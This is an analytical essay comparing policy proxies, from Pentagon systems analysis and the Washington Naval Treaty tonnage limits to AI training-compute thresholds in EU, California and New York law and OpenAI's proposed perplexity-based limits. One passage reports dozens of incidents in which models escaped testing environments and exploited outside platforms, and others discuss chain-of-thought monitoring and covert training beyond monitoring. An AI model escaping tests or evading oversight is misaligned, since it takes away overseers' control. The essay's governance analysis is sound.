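In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), which Jackson's subcommittee reprinted, Wildavsky wanted to keep analysis but separate it from the annual budget. He complained that agencies were so busy sorting every activity into programs and filling in forms that they had little time to study the few questions where a study might help. Enthoven partly agreed. The Pentagon had been able to draw on at least ten years of research at RAND, and he did not think a presidential order could give a housing agency the same advantage.

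James Schlesinger, then at RAND, was harder to place on either side. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (Schlesinger, 1967), he thought Congress had paid too much attention to whether cost-effectiveness was desirable in principle. He cared more about how it would work among officials with their own interests, and he expected the Pentagon to be a poor model for civilian agencies. In a memorandum that Jackson's subcommittee requested the next year, *Uses and Abuses of Analysis* (Schlesinger, 1968), he argued that analysis can investigate a problem and sharpen a decision-maker's intuition, but that the decision still depends heavily on what that person wants.

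Schlesinger also thought American strategists understood their opponent poorly. In 1968 he wrote, "Strategy depends on the image of the foe," a remark that the American think tank NIPP (2024) quotes in a paper on his work. He complained that Americans had gone from seeing the Soviets as people who understood only force to seeing them as reasonable partners much like themselves. This criticism applies to judgment as much as to calculation, because a strategist with no model could have held either view.

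Jackson's objections were milder than his reputation as McNamara's opponent suggests. At a hearing in July 1968, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Planning-Programming-Budgeting* (1968), he accepted that many of the factors in defense decisions could in principle be quantified. He worried about foreign policy, where intangibles often mattered more and plans seldom lasted. He warned that looking for "quantitative surrogates for qualitative judgments" could create useless paperwork and, more seriously, distort the question. Jackson had his own grievance, because Boeing, a major employer in his state, had lost the F-111 contract. But the witness that day, William Gaud, who ran the foreign aid program and liked PPBS, said formal analysis was of limited use for the short-term political aid that went mostly to Vietnam.

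Schelling similarly wrote in *PPBS and foreign affairs* (1968) that foreign affairs often demanded hard choices based on judgment, in a world that changed faster than people could gain experience of it. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), Roland McKean, who had helped invent program budgeting, came to fear that officials could use it to centralize control and suppress alternatives.

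McKean's fear is the most serious of these objections, because Enthoven's defense depends on people outside the secretary's office being able to challenge the figures. Publishing the assumptions did little good if no outsider could or would check them, and Congress was not always eager to do so. Senator Karl Mundt complained that legislators had to choose between defense systems although they were neither engineers nor economists. Enthoven and Smith, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (2021), found it ironic that some members did not seem to want the better information they were getting.

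### A recent version of the charge

In *How data wrecked American warfare* (2025), the engineer and essayist Stephen Pimentel blames McNamara's methods for failures from Vietnam to Afghanistan and for those of the F-35 fighter. He argues that McNamara confused what officials can count with what they understand, and that the remedy is better discernment, not more data. He admires the foreign policy realists Hans Morgenthau and Henry Kissinger.

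Pimentel is right that officers inflated body counts and that the count could not measure the enemy's endurance. But his essay treats the body count and systems analysis as one thing. Combat units produced the count, while the systems analysts used their own counts of firefights and replacements to argue that attrition would fail. Pimentel also says that American forces bombed villages to produce favorable statistics. The best evidence on the hamlet scores shows instead that planners bombed some villages because a rounding rule had given those villages a lower grade.

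The F-35 fits his argument poorly. By his own account, it ran late and over budget because it had to satisfy several services with conflicting requirements, which is how Enthoven and Smith explained the F-111. A cost-effectiveness study might have been wrong about the F-35, but the fault he describes is a failure to refuse the services' requests.

Pimentel also doesn't test the alternative in the same way. More than 20,000 Americans died in Vietnam after Kissinger became national security adviser in January 1969, and South Vietnam still fell. Kissinger's judgment may have been better than McNamara's, but nobody could inspect it for hidden assumptions. A government that followed Pimentel's advice would need a way to tell discernment from confidence, and he doesn't offer one.

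In one of his examples, a country can meet its carbon emissions target by moving heavy industry abroad and importing the goods, which lowers its reported figure but not the world's emissions. Asking officials to judge each country's conduct as a whole would not solve this, because each government would judge its own conduct and its rivals would not accept the result.

### Numbers that rivals can agree on

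Schelling had explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* why an arbitrary number can help in this situation. He asked 42 people to call heads or tails, knowing that they would win a prize only if they made the same call as a partner they could not talk to. Thirty-six called heads. Two people drawn at random from the 42 would match about 75 percent of the time, against 50 percent if everyone had flipped a coin. Heads is no better than tails, but each person could expect the other to think of it first.

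He thought that rivals bargaining over the limits of a war face a similar problem. They want different things, but they may both prefer some limit to none, and they need one that each expects the other to respect. Armies could agree to use poison gas only against soldiers, or only in defense, but "no gas" is simpler, and any use clearly breaks it. Once a side has crossed that line, no other stopping point is as obvious. A round number or an existing boundary can work the same way if both sides recognize it.

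Treaties are also easier to verify when they limit things people can count. A government can photograph missile silos or watch ships under construction, and it can show other governments what it found. If a treaty allowed each side "adequate" forces, nobody could prove a violation. Negotiators may therefore choose a number they know is a poor proxy. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, although the warheads would do the damage.

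### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 shows how much a crude limit can do and how it goes wrong. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building larger and larger battleships. The treaty limited their navies, and those of France and Italy, by displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.

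| | Battleships and battlecruisers, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The limits for cruisers were 10,000 tons and 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked.

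The ratio between the three largest navies was 5:5:3, which Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed as a reflection of their existing strength. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60 because its naval planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60 percent, 1.67 times. The planners' rule was no more certain than McNamara's percentages, but it made a small difference in the ratio seem vital.

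Japan accepted 60 percent in return for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. It also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. To compensate, the negotiators let the other two navies keep or build more ships. They raised all three totals by 5 percent from Hughes's original 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons, which left the ratio unchanged. We would expect this from Schelling's argument, since reopening the ratio would have reopened the whole bargain.

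The limits greatly restrained the navies. Hughes's opening proposal covered 66 battleships and battlecruisers, finished, under construction or planned, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The final list differed only slightly. Britain gave up four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, and both Britain and Japan dropped designs for ships with 18-inch guns. Neither the United States nor Japan started another battleship until 1937.

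But navies moved much of their effort into cruisers. The cruiser limit was high enough to cover the largest British cruisers then in service, and it soon became the standard size for new ones. By the end of 1930 the five navies had started building roughly 50 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches. A conference in London that year limited those too, allowing the United States 18, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan then built the *Mogami* class, which counted as light cruisers because they carried 6.1-inch guns, fifteen on each ship. The Americans answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan later replaced the *Mogami* class's guns with 8-inch ones.

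Carriers were a more important case. The United States and Japan each converted into carriers large hulls that the treaty barred them from finishing as battlecruisers or battleships. In the Second World War, carriers proved more dangerous than the battleships that had been the main concern in 1921. The treaty limited carriers, but it allowed far more of them than any navy then had. It also exempted carriers under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to stay below that weight. The 1930 agreement removed the exemption.

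Governments also understated displacement. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers weighed between 11,000 and 12,000 tons, and several Japanese cruisers were about 1,000 tons too heavy. The United States listed the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each, though they weighed about 36,000. It justified the extra weight with a clause that let navies add protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships.

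The treaty had no inspectors, and an observer could not easily have spotted an overweight ship. A cruiser 600 feet long and 60 feet wide covers about 25,000 square feet of water, allowing for its pointed ends. Since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton, each extra foot of depth means about 720 more tons, so a ship 1,000 tons overweight would sit about 17 inches deeper. But the treaty measured ships without fuel, and 2,000 tons of fuel would lower the same ship by nearly three feet. British engineers were able to examine the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* closely only because an accident in 1936 forced it into dry dock at Gibraltar.

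The cheating was small compared with the reductions. If Japan's eight largest cruisers of the 1920s were each 1,200 tons overweight, the total excess was 9,600 tons. Hughes had asked Japan to give up about 449,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, nearly 47 times as much.

### When a crude limit helps

These effects fit into a simple formula, measured in tons of battleship or their equivalent:

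net reduction = cut × (1 − share diverted × relative threat) − hidden excess

The cut is how much less of the limited weapon a country builds. The share diverted is the part of the saved effort that the country puts into other weapons, and the relative threat is how much that effort worries a rival compared with the same effort put into battleships. The table's figures are illustrative and assume a cut of 100,000 tons and a hidden excess of 5,000.

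| Share diverted | Relative threat | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 75,000 tons |
| 80% | 0.5 | 55,000 tons |
| 80% | 1.25 | −5,000 tons |

A limit has no effect if it is too high to force any cuts. If it does force cuts, its exact level matters less than how the saved effort is used. Making the cut 5,000 tons smaller would lower the first result by only 4,000 tons, but moving from the first row to the last turns a useful treaty into a harmful one. The Washington limits could be arbitrary because 34,000 or 36,000 tons would have worked about as well as 35,000, but the treaty's value still depended on what navies built instead. The treaty probably had a large net benefit where navies built cruisers instead, while the effect of carriers is harder to judge because navies would have built some of them anyway.

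The parties also need to discover a violation and respond before the violator gains much from it. A battleship took three or four years to build, so a rival that noticed one on the slipway could start its own. The treaty required two years' notice from any country that wanted to leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Less than a year later, Japan began building the *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. The treaty couldn't keep an unwilling government in, but it gave the others a warning that a private judgment in Tokyo would not have given them. A limit on something that people can copy or hide in a few days, such as AI software, would leave much less time to respond.

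## Does a training-compute threshold pick out the dangerous AI models?

AI software is easy to copy and hide, but training a powerful model is harder to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Several laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which models need extra attention. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York chose 10^26, ten times as many.

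On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, and lawmakers in both states had meant to catch such models.

### Counting the operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, while a program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions more accurate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the program makes successful outputs more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second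 stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and honest assistant.

For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text, a standard estimate is:

pretraining compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

Making a prediction takes two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more for each. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those *N* is the number of active parameters.

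Pretraining a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 3.6 × 10^25. If the model then generates 5 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and trains on all of them, it uses about eight more operations per parameter per token, two for generating and six for training. This adds 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The total of 5.2 × 10^25 is well over the European threshold and about half the American one.

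An Nvidia H100, a common training chip of the mid-2020s, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second if it runs at 40 percent of its rated speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Reaching 10^25 would take a tenth as many chips and about $14 million. Newer chips are faster, so both costs should fall.

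### The legal thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the category because of its abilities or number of users.

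The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California adopted it in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. The strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model above the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, these developers must publish safety frameworks that explain how they identify, assess and reduce major risks.

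New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research organization. The paper found that these frameworks are more alike in what developers should do than in which developers they cover.

These thresholds are triggers, and crossing one does not make a model illegal. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law, so it did not claim that every model below the threshold was safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later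 policies and treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open question. A rough number is easier to defend for gathering evidence than for deciding which models the public may use.

The final law was narrower than earlier drafts. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. A state agency reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

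### The argument in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute was the most suitable first filter available because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure, since a large training run needs a data center and many chips. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

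Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, with the test results helping to determine what safety measures a model needed. They also expected regulators to update the threshold.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* two months later. Hooker thought the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Better data, better algorithms and techniques applied after pretraining can all improve a model without much more compute. Nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at a given scale, so she saw little basis for choosing one number over another. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changes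 and combining them with other measures of risk.

One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models outperformed within a year. Among them was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had 8 billion parameters, 4 percent of Falcon's 180 billion. But Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama, 19 percent of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. Parameter counts therefore exaggerate her point, but a fivefold reduction in compute in seven months is still large enough to move a model from well above a legal threshold to well below it.

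Both sides thought compute was a flawed measure that would need updating, but they disagreed about whether it was good enough to use in the meantime. The answer depended on how often important models would fall below the threshold, which nobody could check in 2024 because the leading companies kept their compute figures secret.

### What McCandlish disclosed

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's chief architect. He made his statement on X, and the fullest account of it is *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He wrote that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He expects progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. He still considers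 compute an important foundation of AI development, but he wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as at the size of single training runs.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that started an argument about the disclosure. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so if McCandlish had meant pretraining alone, some of the models might still have crossed the legal threshold.

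McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. "Most" suggests that some Claude models used more than 10^26 operations, and those could include the most powerful ones. A model below 10^26 might still be far above 10^25, so his statement is evidence against the American threshold but not the European one.

Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who replied to backslashN, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8, fell below the threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models did not. He had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. After the disclosure, he lowered his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

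Nesov knows the subject well and based his earlier guess on Anthropic's prices and the capacity of its chips, but he now thinks it was about four times too high. His new guess may be wrong too. This weakens one of Heim and Koessler's points. An inspector inside a data center might be able to check a developer's figure, but an outsider can't work it out from the finished product, so even an accurate count is no use to a regulator who doesn't receive it.

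The disclosure weakens more seriously the idea that compute tracks capability closely enough to sort models. McCandlish's statement means that the threshold misses some models that were better than all earlier ones when they came out. A defender could reply that the developer with the most compute also benefits from better algorithms, so its largest models will remain the most capable. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, the threshold still covers the very top of Anthropic's range.

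Some of those smaller models may also have gained some of their abilities from a larger one. Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly from the outputs of Mythos 5, a process called distillation. In that case, the threshold would have caught the larger training run that had to come first, even though it missed Opus 4.8. A regulator would get some early warning of a new capability but wouldn't learn which models have it.

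According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, outside the rules. If he is right, the threshold has already excluded the kind of incident that SB 53 is partly meant to bring to the state's attention. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but California has many others to examine. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

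Anthropic had an interest in publishing the figure, because it was promoting a federal AI bill and a reputation for training models efficiently is good for business. McCandlish acknowledged that the company doesn't know its rivals' figures, though it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, other companies may have fewer important models below the threshold. But he was arguing for a rule that he expected to burden Anthropic more than most developers, and he accepted that disclosure would help competitors.

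None of this looks much like Goodhart's law, because compute would have become a weaker proxy for capability even if no law had mentioned it. A company could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid paperwork, but it has much stronger reasons to save compute, which is expensive and scarce. Before the disclosure, an employee of the evaluation group METR wrote that more efficient use of compute, rather than more compute, appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

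### Can governments still monitor training?

backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for most proposed international agreements to slow AI, because they depend on monitoring large groups of chips. One of them, called Plan A, would make improvements in algorithms public, on the theory that anyone with enough chips to exploit them would be under observation. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored groups could get there sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's authors had expected, so a pause could not last as long.

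Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which may be more than an ordinary Claude model uses. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that improvements since then have made training three times as efficient. Under those assumptions, someone who knew all the improvements would still need about 10^26 operations to match it.

His figures are guesses, but the reasoning holds for others:

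compute needed after *t* years = compute needed now ÷ *g*^*t*

Here *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If *g* is 3, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 in a year, about 3.3 × 10^25 in two years and 1.1 × 10^25 in three. It would fall below the American threshold after one year and the European one after a little more than three. Over the first three years, the number of H100s needed to train it in 100 days would fall from 87,000 to about 3,200, which would make the project much easier to hide.

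So backslashN and Nesov mainly argue about how much time is left. A training run takes months, far less time than building a battleship did, and anyone with the finished model can copy it without repeating the run.

### Lowering the number

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for the models of large developers. It had earlier supported SB 53 with the higher figure, and McCandlish said Anthropic regarded that figure as a starting point. The lower figure also appears in a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and *Politico* published in October.

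24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump had appointed as an adviser on AI, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He was willing to consider some of its ideas if they applied only to true frontier companies. His worry about the compute threshold is reasonable, because a well-funded startup can already afford a $14 million training run and the price is falling. But a revenue test like California's would exempt nearly all startups whatever the compute threshold, so the objection depends on how the bill defines a large developer.

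The draft also drew criticism for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a bill can cover many companies and require little of them. Lowering the threshold covers more models but doesn't make them safer if the duties are slight.

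A lower threshold would also go out of date. If efficiency triples every year, cutting the threshold tenfold delays the problem by a little over two years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the delay is one year, and legislatures can take that long to amend a law.

One alternative is to adjust the count for efficiency. Nesov and other researchers use "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by how much more efficient current methods are than older ones. The Pentagon's equivalent megaton was a similar adjustment, but any physicist could check it, whereas the efficiency of a training method is a trade secret that changes every few months. Effective compute would give a regulator a better proxy for capability but would lose much of the appeal of raw compute, which people outside the company can count.

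### Revenue and capability tests

Lawmakers could test something other than compute. The table applies four rules to five imaginary models. The first two rules cover a model only if it meets the stated compute threshold and its company has $500 million in revenue. The third covers every model from a company with that much revenue.

| Model | Operations | Developer's revenue | Dangerous ability? | 10^26 and revenue | 10^25 and revenue | Revenue alone | Capability test |
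|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's biggest model | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Same company's efficient model | 7 × 10^25 | $10 billion | Yes | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small model distilled from the biggest | 5 × 10^24 | $10 billion | Yes | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Startup's model | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
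| Large company's translation model | 1.5 × 10^25 | $10 billion | No | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Adding a revenue test to a compute test can only remove companies from coverage. This protects small developers but doesn't bring in the models that McCandlish described. A revenue test alone would cover those models, but also every minor product that a large company makes. It would still miss the startup, a case for which California's lawmakers expected to need another law.

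The capability test classifies all five models correctly only because the table assumes that someone has tested each one and that the tests work. In practice, a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, so the result comes too late to decide what precautions that training required. Evaluators can overlook an ability or make too few attempts to bring it out. Someone also has to decide which abilities matter, and a company that doesn't want to find a dangerous ability has little reason to test thoroughly.

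A compute threshold and a capability test can make up for each other's weaknesses if a regulator uses them in order. The regulator would use a low compute threshold, known before training begins, to decide who has to run tests, and then use the results to decide who faces heavier duties. This is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024. McCandlish's disclosure is a stronger argument for lowering the compute threshold than for abolishing it.

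The cost of testing limits how low the threshold can be set. If notification and testing cost $500,000, an illustrative figure, they would add less than 4 percent to the cost of a $14 million training run at 10^25 operations. At 10^24 operations, they would add 36 percent. A university lab might abandon a training run because of that added cost, and the lower threshold would give a regulator many more reports to read.

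A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combined tests of size and capability. It listed six measures of a company's size: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or in AI revenue, more than 500 AI employees, and training above 10^26 operations. The company's AI also had to exceed a capability threshold, which a new commission would define. The size requirement would have exempted startups from the capability test. But the commission could have adjusted the compute figure by regulation, a power the legislature had removed from SB 53.

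The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 rely less on thresholds. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations would no longer be exempt from the basic rules, but a state with a limited number of inspectors would still have to decide whose models to examine first.

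## Can AI progress be limited by a text-prediction score?

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking how well a newly pretrained model predicts text it has never seen, rather than how much compute went into training it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's scores, although AI companies usually keep such scores secret, and argued that the industry should use the measure to set shared safety standards.

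Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with his company's scores and a list of reasons the measure would make a poor limit on its own. The two men agree on a good deal but disagree about what to measure. According to Fortune (2026), both signed a letter earlier in the year asking for government help in building a way to slow frontier AI if necessary.

### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss depends on the probabilities *p* that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens:

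loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. The natural logarithms add up to −4.13, so the loss is 1.03 and the perplexity is 2.8. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. More than half the loss comes from the third token. A better model that gave that token a probability of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.86 and a perplexity of 2.4.

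A lower loss means better predictions, so a ceiling on what models can do takes the form of a minimum loss.

Prediction is also a form of compression. A program can store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, and thinks that most other training methods only use the intelligence this produces. This is somewhat plausible because working out what a computer program does helps a model predict its next line.

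### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code. *GPT 4.5*, notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the code a very good test because "we know [it] is not out there", so a model cannot have memorized it. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main scores. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

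| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, and the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Major results on open mathematical problems |

Even a small fall in average loss, from 0.99 to 0.76, can reflect such a large change in ability because much of any program consists of brackets and repeated names that even a weak model predicts easily. If the whole improvement came from the hardest tenth of the tokens, the loss on those tokens fell by 2.3, so the newer model gave each of them about ten times the probability.

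Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks, the standard tests of particular skills, because models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark and it stops being useful. OpenAI has used the same loss scale for years, and he thinks it has been a reliable sign of new abilities. When the company switched to a model with a loss of around 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks a similar burst could happen in AI research itself from 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring work can keep up.

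He therefore wants companies to adopt what he calls "common limits". In Kaplan's summary, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone, after which the next limit would apply. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

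Pachocki wants the limits to rest on perplexity and other measurements, but he names no cutoff. He expects more field-changing abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which ability would arrive at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz). Whoever picks a cutoff will have to make a judgment much as McNamara did when he settled on 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population.

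### Limits relative to people

On November 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be impossible for humans to control even if it were perfectly aligned.

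Pachocki's measure is poorly suited to this kind of limit because people are bad at guessing the next token. Language models from several years ago were already better at it, although they could not do most people's jobs. A company could still set a limit at the loss of some model that people had learned to supervise, but it would need other tests to compare models with people.

### The fall in 2026

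Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how quickly OpenAI's loss had been falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models released since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

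The difference matters to anyone setting a limit, because going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

The multiple is uncertain because the second line is fitted to models released over less than a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give multiples from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small test set.

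Even if the numbers are right, they may not mean that research has become seven times as productive. A LessWrong member in *gw's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Brockman had described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power it already had. The member thought METR should have treated this as the default explanation, which seems reasonable. Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a less clear acceleration in Anthropic's curve.

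A harder problem for Pachocki is that other measures of AI progress show no break in early 2026. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's similar index shows one. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the ECI, found that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's loss hardly changed during that period.

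In a note of December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use extra output. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well could score higher on benchmarks without any improvement in its basic predictions. The benchmarks may also be missing something, as METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) warns.

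### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. His evidence includes OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
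| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Between OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Faisal (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If the industry had set a minimum loss of 0.89 in 2023, it would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else that OpenAI released before 2026.

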